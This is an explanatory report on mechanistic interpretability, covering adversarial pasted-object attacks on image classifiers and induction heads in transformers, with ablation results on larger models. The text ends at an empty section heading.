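# Predicting and fixing neural network behaviour from known circuits: the main cases and how far each generalizes

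## What it means to predict or fix behaviour from a circuit, with first examples from image classifiers

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and test the components of a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. They pick a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the part of the network that carries it out, which is called a circuit. A circuit may only explain behaviour that people have already observed, or it may also support predictions about how the network will behave in untested cases, which inputs will make it fail, or which internal changes will remove one behaviour and leave the rest intact. Researchers have made such predictions since about 2019, first about image classifiers and later about language models, and others have since checked several of them.

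### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input using those weights, so a classifier has a new set of activations for each photograph. A neuron is one position in a layer, with one activation. For example, an image classifier might have a neuron whose activation rises whenever there is water in the picture.

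Much of the later work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary".

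At every token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. At the last word of the example, "to", this vector initially represents only that word and its position. By the final layer, it has to contain enough information to rank "Mary" above "John".

Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word can put most of its weight on the position of "Mary" and copy the name forward. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads in each. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers. They are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time and add new content to it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where representations of the man and of sport may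 combine into something like "discussion about basketball".

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Researchers often track the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so if the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John".

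Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature is therefore a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, that represents something recognizable, such as a plural subject or the red stitching on a ball. One tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features.

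Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections through which one component affects another. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In the Mary and John sentence, the circuit includes heads that mark "John" as a repeated name and heads that copy the remaining name to the end.

Researchers test whether a component has a causal role in a circuit by intervening on the model as it runs. Ablation switches a component off. If the logit difference collapses when they ablate a head that copies "Mary", the model's answer depends on that head. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received in training. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they instead used the component's average output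 over many sentences with different names. The average no longer shows which name the head was carrying, but still shows that it was carrying a name. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. For example, researchers can run the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, then insert one head's activation from that run into the Mary and John run to see how much the answer depended on that head. They can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. If what is left performs almost as well as the full model, the circuit has high faithfulness.

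### Explaining, predicting, breaking and repairing

More than one explanation can usually account for behaviour that has already been observed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a translation model that renders "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine doctor. Suppose one neuron drives the choice of the masculine article, and in the training data every doctor was a man and every man a doctor. The neuron may detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it may equally detect men, in which case the model has no such bias. Both explanations fit every training sentence. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because only a detector of men should activate on it.

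In this report, an advance prediction is a claim about a model's behaviour that someone derives from a circuit's mechanism and states before measuring the behaviour. In machine learning, "prediction" ordinarily means any output of a model. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the scientific meaning, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions.

Interpretability researchers routinely predict how a model will respond to interventions, such as how far the logit difference will fall after an ablation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers rarely predict how the unmodified model will treat new inputs. To show that this can be done, they trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under one, a string was correct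 if it had as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the other, the parentheses had to nest properly. The rules disagree on strings like ")(", and attention patterns on ordinary strings were a good guide to which rule a model would apply to such strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads concerned, they found that some worked against the nesting rule, even though those heads' attention patterns indicated that the model would follow it. An attention pattern can therefore predict a behaviour without helping to cause it, so a successful prediction does not by itself show that the researcher has the mechanism right.

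Constructing a failure requires a more specific prediction. A researcher who knows which cue a model relies on may be able to cause a wrong answer deliberately by building an input that contains the cue without the thing it normally accompanies. Because the researcher specifies the input and often the wrong answer too, the prediction is easy to check and hard to reinterpret afterwards.

Editing changes the model rather than the input. Researchers remove or weaken a component to eliminate one behaviour, such as a profession classifier's reliance on the gender of the person described. A circuit must meet a stricter standard for editing than for prediction, because the edited component must be responsible for the unwanted behaviour and very little else.

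### What to ask of each case

Researchers have predicted a behaviour from a circuit only if they made the claim before they measured the behaviour. If they try many inputs, keep the ones that fool the model and then find a mechanism that fits, they have an explanation rather than a prediction, however neat the result looks. The number of failed attempts matters almost as much as the number of successes, and papers often leave it out.

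A prediction or fix based on a circuit needs to be compared with simpler methods, because a classifier's errors show up in ordinary testing and retraining on better data often fixes them. The essay *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine-learning techniques are the better choice for any problem that is easy to detect from behaviour. Its companion, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, argues that if an insight lets researchers solve a problem that no one else can solve, even a toy one, this is evidence that the insight is real. By that standard, a demonstration without a serious comparison is weak evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists several promising practical results with sparse autoencoders, including removing bias from classifiers, but notes that each comes from a detailed study of a single example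 and that the baselines vary in rigour.

A result found on one set of prompts, one model or one task may not hold on others. Some researchers hope it will because of the universality hypothesis, according to which similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí say that without it the effort to understand large models would be practically doomed, since every network might solve the same task in its own way. But a finding can fail to generalize even within one model. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found a feature connected with refusing requests in activations from chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the researchers fed the same model ordinary web text.

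An edit also needs to be checked for damage to other behaviours. Lee and colleagues describe three ways in which interventions on features go wrong. An intervention may shift several behaviours at once, it may work on one input but not on a similar one, or several different features may appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them. They ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By their own rough scoring, none of four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps and probes) meets all three standards. Theirs is a position paper and the scoring is a matter of judgement, but experimenters can measure side effects.

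### The whale, the baseball and the shark

Researchers working on image classifiers were among the first to study a network's features and then build an input to fool it. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional network applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so each layer produces a separate activation vector for each patch.

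To make an atlas they ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position. They laid the vectors out in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together, drew a grid over the layout and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average they then generated a synthetic picture, by optimizing an image until it produced roughly that activation. The resulting map has regions of fur, water, lettering, fruit and so on. They also estimated how much each vector supports each label, by multiplying the activation vector h by the gradient of the label's logit:

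attribution to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit(c)

The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations grow. The estimate is straightforward in the last layer before the output, where the relation is linear, but it is only an approximation in earlier layers.

Carter and colleagues found ways to make the classifier fail by comparing similar classes. They plotted activations by how much more they supported one label than the other. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the diver's side, which the network strongly associated with "steam locomotive". They thought the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching of a baseball. They therefore pasted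 a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

Pasted noodles, which the atlas associated with "wok", were less effective at changing the classification from "frying pan". The noodle-like pictures lay nearer the middle of the atlas's comparison between the two classes, so the difference in attribution was smaller, which is consistent with a weaker effect. Carter and colleagues gave this reason after seeing the result, so it is an explanation rather than a second successful prediction.

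They then tested sets of ten patches, each including one of the examples they had shown, on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class in question. The patches switched the label to the intended one in about 2 in 5 images. When they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about half. As a control, they compared each object with a patch of random noise, since any patch might disrupt the classification just by covering part of the whale.

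A rate of 40 per cent is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, and the objects came from reading the atlas, which Carter and colleagues say revealed the patches before they knew to look for them. But they warn that not all comparisons between classes turn up such patches and that not all the pictures in an atlas have an effect. They don't count the failures, so the 2 in 5 is the success rate of the patches they tested, not of the method. They also tried only one network. They acknowledge that adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes directly to fool a classifier, work much more reliably, and that a different approach would probably be better for finding weaknesses systematically. The baseball's advantage is that a person can say what it is and why it works.

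### Descriptions of neurons, and what to paste

The following year Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the pictures with short logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and looked for a combination of human-made labels that covered the same regions. They measured the fit by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels covered by both the unit and the formula divided by the number covered by at least one of them. They tried single labels first, then extended the ten best candidates with AND, OR and NOT. For one unit, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

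Because these units feed directly into the final classification, a single weight measures how strongly each one supports a given scene label. The unit for non-blue water supports "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the label changed to "grotto". The unit's formula gives good reason to expect a lower score for "swimming hole", but not to expect "grotto" in particular. Another unit, which supports "clean room", also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

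Mu and Andreas also tried both examples on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, which were trained on the same collection of scenes. Blue water produced "grotto" in many of the models, which they take as a sign that the networks had picked up a bias in the shared training data. The igloo did not work across models and seems to be a quirk of the network they had examined. Within ResNet-18, they also varied the size and position of the pasted object. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was very small, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. They report no overall success rate to compare with the 2 in 5 for the atlas patches.

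They applied the same procedure to a language task, in which a network reads two sentences and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". So they took a pair of sentences about three women preparing a meal and changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network answered "contradiction", although the right answer was now "neutral". Two years earlier, other researchers had used the simpler method of counting words in the training data and found that "nobody" was among the words most closely tied to the contradiction label. The neuron added evidence that this particular network had learned to use that association, and of where in the network it did so.

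The formulas also match the units only loosely. The average overlap between a unit and its description was 0.059 with a single label and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, where a perfect match would score 1. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and found that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, later objected that the descriptions cover only a neuron's highest activations. Such a formula is good enough to suggest an object worth pasting, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what the network does with an ordinary photograph.

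### The same images without the reading

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested a simpler method in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program first optimizes synthetic patches that make a classifier confuse one class with another. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those whose activations in the network's second-to-last layer are most similar to the patches', and keeps the ten that work best when pasted into an image. The program uses the network's activations, but nobody has to interpret a feature or a neuron.

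The program was tested on nine successful pasted-object examples on ImageNet from earlier work, three of them from the activation atlases. It found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the objects resembled those that people had found by hand. But it was given the pair of classes to attack, and finding that pair had been part of the original discovery. A broader search removed this help. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the program attacked the five classes that the network most often confused with it, producing 50,000 patches for 5,000 pairs. About 7 per cent of the patches succeeded at least half the time at random positions, and the best patch did so for about a fifth of the pairs. By comparison, 10.4 per cent of patches cut from real pictures of the target class succeeded that often.

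Patches worked much better when the two classes were similar. When Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the images. The early successes involved similar pairs, such as whales and sharks or corridors and clean rooms, which partly explains why they worked.

People therefore did not need to understand the features to find such failures, at least once they had the idea of looking for them. That idea came from first reading the features, which also explained each failure in terms a person could follow.

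Both early studies identify a detector near the output and estimate its effect on the label, but neither traces a full circuit. They don't follow the computation back through the earlier layers to show how the network comes to treat stitching and teeth alike, or ablate the detector to see whether the mistake goes away. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that the neuron descriptions their method produces cannot by themselves establish a definite causal chain from input to decision.

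## Induction heads and the sudden rise of in-context learning, 2021 to 2022

In December 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a circuit in a small language model from the input tokens to the prediction, whereas the studies of image classifiers had stopped at detectors near the output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described two attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence, and named the second an induction head. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads may produce most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without any change to its weights. Many of the same people worked on both papers, so they already knew the mechanism when they studied its effects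 on larger models.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

In the nonsense sequence "tin rope lamp tin", a sensible guess for the next word is "rope", because "rope" followed "tin" the first time. An induction head makes this kind of guess for any pair of tokens A and B, raising the probability of B when A appears again if B followed A earlier.

An attention head performs two separate computations. One sets how much weight each earlier position gets, and the other sets what the head copies from those positions. For the weights, the head computes a vector called a query at the current position i and a vector called a key at each position j up to and including i:

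score of position j = qᵢ · kⱼ, where qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

Here x is the residual stream at a position, and W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Two more learned matrices, W_V and W_O, transform the residual stream at the attended positions into the vector that the head adds at the current one. Elhage and colleagues call the half of the head that computes the weights its QK (query-key) circuit, and the half that computes the added vector its OV (output-value) circuit.

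The first of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position it attends mainly to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. After the first layer, the residual stream therefore holds two pieces of information at each position:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, added by the first head | Does the preceding token match the current "tin"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tin | none | no |
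| 2 | rope | tin | yes |
| 3 | lamp | rope | no |
| 4 (current) | tin | lamp | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, its query represents "tin", while its key at each position represents the token just before it, shown in the third column. Only the key at position 2 matches, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position, "rope", by raising its logit. If the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

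The procedure doesn't depend on which words A and B are, so the model needs no stored table of likely pairs. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that an induction head does something closer to abstract reasoning, or to implementing an algorithm.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. If the attention weights are held fixed and a rescaling step is ignored, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the input tokens. They could therefore multiply the matrices along each path through the model and read the product as a large table of which tokens affect which others.

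Elhage and colleagues first measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. In their two-layer model, one previous-token head fed into the keys of several second-layer heads, which they call K-composition. They then computed eigenvalues to check whether these second-layer heads did the matching and copying that the algorithm requires. If a matrix turns a vector into a multiple of itself, that multiple is an eigenvalue. In the matrix that maps attended tokens to logits, a positive eigenvalue means roughly that a group of tokens raises its own probability, which is copying. In the matrix that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, it means that a token attends to positions just after earlier occurrences of the same token, which is matching. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the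 induction heads all had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices.

Elhage and colleagues considered whether this check was circular, since they had noticed these heads because of their large K-composition and then examined the same K-composition. They answered that large K-composition need not be positive, and that its size gives no reason to expect the copying matrix to be positive either. They also conceded that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy.

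If the heads match and copy in the way described, they should also do so on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues also tested this by repeating a random sequence three times, and the heads attended to the right places. This prediction, made in advance, was small but could easily have failed. They show the attention patterns for an example and give no error rate.

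Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a more quantitative test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group trained two-layer models, replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one, and measured how much of the head's contribution remained, on a scale where ablating the head scores 0 per cent and leaving it unchanged scores 100. An exact previous-token pattern scored 99 per cent. For the induction head, attention only to exact matches and to the first token scored about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, so that A B C makes C more likely after a later A B, raised this to about 75 per cent.

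The original model was also more complex than it first appeared. Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had affected their diagram of how the heads connect. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. That would allow them to match on more than one token, as the heads studied at Redwood did.

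### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the residual stream that a head reads at position 2 contains "rope" but nothing about "tin". The attention score can depend only on the current token and the token it is compared with, not on anything before that second token. The model can still copy "rope" if it has learned from its training data that "rope" often follows "tin". Elhage and colleagues found this cruder kind of copying in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model.

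They also derived a type of error from the weights of one-layer models. A head there affects three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. Its effect is a product of two parts:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

The first part is how strongly the current token b attends to the earlier token a, and the second is how much a raises the logit for the next token c. No term links b directly to c. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such unwanted entries in the weights, though they chose their printed examples partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how often these errors affect the model's predictions or how much they worsen its performance.

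Later proofs support the claim about depth. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can't solve the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one, which needs only one head per layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are also enough for induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

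### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the six "full-scale" models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't read circuits from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. They fed the models 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. They also measured whether each head raised the logit of the token it attended to. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measurements from the weights.

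For in-context learning they used the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction, and the unit is the nat. They defined:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

They averaged this over 10,000 pieces of text, each 512 tokens long. The score is negative when a model predicts better with more context, but they report it without the minus sign. They chose positions 50 and 500 fairly arbitrarily, and other choices led to the same conclusions. The score is a broad measure of how much context helps. In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as translation, and the model has to complete a new one.

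In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The main text puts the jump between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, but the technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

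Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, a short stretch where it fell more steeply than just before or after. Olsson and colleagues call the whole transition a phase change. The training loss averages over a great many tokens, and they note that even the emergence of arithmetic would barely show in it. One-layer models formed no induction heads, developed little in-context learning and showed no bump.

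Olsson and colleagues make six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they grade the strength of each for three groups of models:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form at the same time as the jump | medium | medium | medium |
| A change to the architecture moves both | medium | medium | weak |
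| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | no data |
| Some induction heads also perform more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
| The mechanism ought to help with later tokens | weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in the measurements | – | – | analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" considers other reasons why induction heads might form at the same time as the jump in in-context learning. The same jump appeared in small models trained on a different dataset, containing only internet books. According to the paper, the jump also doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings. In the small models, however, the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the jump. One-layer models had the same schedule and no jump, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

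Nobody appears to have forecast the phase change from the circuit. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first discovered the bump in a two-layer model, then thought to check which tokens' losses had changed most, and made the connection to in-context learning. Anyone can see the jump by plotting the loss at two positions during training, without knowing anything about attention heads. The circuit explains what the model has learned at that point and why one-layer models don't learn it. In 2020, researchers had also found that the scaling laws relating a model's loss to its size and training data differ between one-layer and deeper transformers. Olsson and colleagues think the lack of induction heads in one-layer models is a plausible reason.

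### Better at "Dursleys", worse at "Mrs Potter"

To see what had changed in the models' behaviour, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated text. For example, "The Dursleys" appears several times and is split into four tokens, ending with "leys". The model became much better at predicting "leys", as we would expect if an induction head attends to an earlier "Dursleys" and copies the ending.

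The model became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" had appeared twice before, both times followed by "Dursley". An induction head therefore attends to the beginning of "Dursley" and raises its logit, which leaves less probability for "Potter".

Many kinds of progress in training could explain the improvement on "Dursleys", since a better language model should be better at names. The error on "Mrs Potter" is stronger evidence. General improvement wouldn't explain it, whereas a head that copies whatever followed last time has to make it. But Olsson and colleagues report noticing the error when they compared losses, and they describe the passage as a single anecdote. Someone who knew the circuit could have predicted beforehand that the loss would rise on "Mrs Potter". Even then, the result would only have shown that the model copies what came after the last "Mrs",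 and some other circuit might do that too.

### Changing the architecture to move the jump

The best test of a prediction came from a change to the transformer itself. An induction head needs two layers only because its keys have to contain information about the preceding token. If the architecture supplied that information directly, a single layer should be enough. Olsson and colleagues built this into what they call a "smeared key" model. Each head h replaces its key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

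kⱼʰ ← σ(αʰ) kⱼʰ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁ʰ

The model learns the number αʰ in training, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The head has ordinary keys when this value is 1, and each position has the key of the token before it when the value is 0. In "tin rope lamp tin", the key at "rope" would then represent "tin", so a head in the first layer could find the match. The head would still copy "rope", because the content it copies from that position is unmodified.

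If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, the phase change should now occur in one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues predict more cautiously that it might also come earlier in deeper models. They would expect part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time if induction heads were only one of several major causes.

They trained smeared-key models with one and two layers and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, but the ordinary one-layer model did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. They write that the same holds for larger models but present results only for these two sizes.

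This experiment depended on knowing the circuit, because plots of the loss show that one-layer models lack the jump but not which small change to the keys would produce it. The prediction could have failed, since one-layer models might have lacked in-context learning for many other reasons. The prediction and the result appear in the same paper, so readers have only the researchers' account of which came first. But the reasoning follows from the mechanism published in December 2021, and the models had to be designed and trained for the purpose.

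But smeared keys let any head, not just induction heads, take the preceding token into account when it attends, so some of the improvement might come from heads that use this information in another way. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. They say that larger models may also have other mechanisms, and that the main one may change later in training.

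### Switching the heads off

Olsson and colleagues consider ablations their strongest evidence. They removed the small models' heads one at a time, in snapshots taken throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. For each one, they ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then again with one head's output set to zero and every other head held to its recorded pattern. This measures what a head contributes to the output through the content it copies, but not its effect on where later heads attend. It therefore misses most of the previous-token head's role, which is to direct the induction head to the right position.

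In the small attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which measures how much a model gains from context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because many tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. An ablation that damages the general knowledge would make the context matter more, raising the score even though the model as a whole predicts worse.

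They also tested whether removing an induction head undoes the phase change. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, then compared this with the changes after ablating a head. Removing induction heads moved the losses back towards their earlier values.

Olsson and colleagues leave two exceptions to this pattern unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head also looked like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others.

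In attention-only models, the logits are nearly a sum of the heads' separate contributions, so removing one head is a fair way to measure its share. This is harder in models with MLP layers, because a head may matter only in combination with a later MLP layer, or removing it may disturb neurons that it had no useful role in controlling. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the ablations as only suggestive evidence about the main source of in-context learning in small models with MLP layers.

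### From small models to large ones

The full-scale models had the same jump, of about the same size, but Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them. The computation needed for ablations grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes longer.

The researchers also saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, compared with 200 of each small one. The number of training steps doubled from one full-scale snapshot to the next. For all but the two largest models, this puts snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. With snapshots this far apart, two changes can appear to happen together even if one comes well before the other.

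Olsson and colleagues' direct evidence about what induction heads do in large models is a set of selected examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copies random sequences also attends to the right words when the model translates between English, French and German. Another helps with an invented classification task. Each line contains a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ends with a number for that combination of categories, so "June grape" gets the number for a month and a fruit, which is 1. When the model has to supply the number, this head puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25 per cent if it attended equally to all four types. The researchers suggest that such heads match and copy similar meanings as well as identical tokens. The examples don't show how much of the model's in-context learning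 depends on heads of this kind.

The fifth argument starts from the mechanism. An induction head finds earlier cases and copies what came next. It has more cases to draw on as the text gets longer, so it should improve the prediction of later tokens. This makes it very likely that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of any size, but it doesn't establish how much. For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues attribute the jump in in-context learning to induction heads, because they see no other plausible source. Simpler copying heads also exist in one-layer models, which don't have the jump.

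The sixth argument is that large models resemble small ones on all of these measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same. Oddly, in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between positions 50 and 500, was about 0.4 nats in both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measured range begins. A further 0.4 nats is also probably harder to gain when predictions are already good, so the large model may need additional mechanisms. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

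The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. GPT-2 shows signs of an induction head that works with positions. An earlier head finds the previous "tin" and copies its position number to the current "tin", and the induction head then attends to the position after the previous "tin". Tom Lieberum used the behavioural test to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another publicly available family of models, and researchers later found induction heads in the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. These findings are good evidence that the behaviour is widespread, but they don't establish that each model produces it in the same way.

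The alternative Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is a common cause. The phase change may be when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would let induction heads and many other useful combinations form together. Large models have room for more of these combinations, and the others might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The one-layer smeared-key model still went through the phase change, so the jump doesn't require combining layers, but this doesn't rule out a common cause in a 40-layer model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues still described the match in timing as an "interesting coincidence". By then, other researchers had begun to test whether induction heads also drive few-shot learning.

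## Later tests of the induction-head claim, 2023 to 2026

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how far the loss falls between tokens 50 and 500 of an ordinary text, whereas most people use the term to mean few-shot learning. A model can improve on their measure just by copying repeated names, without getting better at few-shot tasks. Later researchers tested both measures on larger models, and others studied what determines when induction heads form.

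### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They found likely induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each of the top-scoring 1 or 3 per cent of all heads with its average over other text. One per cent is about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

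Their first tasks used invented labels, so the models had to learn the rule from the prompt. In one task, a sequence of four letters was labelled "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") were "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") were "Bar". The third task was a harder version with four labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50 on the first two tasks and 25 on the third.

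| Model and task | Full model | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
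| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In the two-label word task, the prompt for "mango shark" never included a pair like "mango monkey", so a head that matched only identical words would have had little useful information. The losses suggest that some of these heads also match categories.

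Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind as the current one. Doing this to 1 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3 per cent, nearly as low as removing the heads did. This is better evidence than the ablations alone, because it ties the drop in accuracy to the attention pattern of an induction head. But the blocked tokens included the labels in the examples, and a different mechanism might need to read those too.

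On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved accuracy. In Llama-3-8B, ablating induction heads equal to 1 per cent of all heads reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113 per cent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, removing induction heads caused no larger loss than removing random ones.

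### Another kind of head

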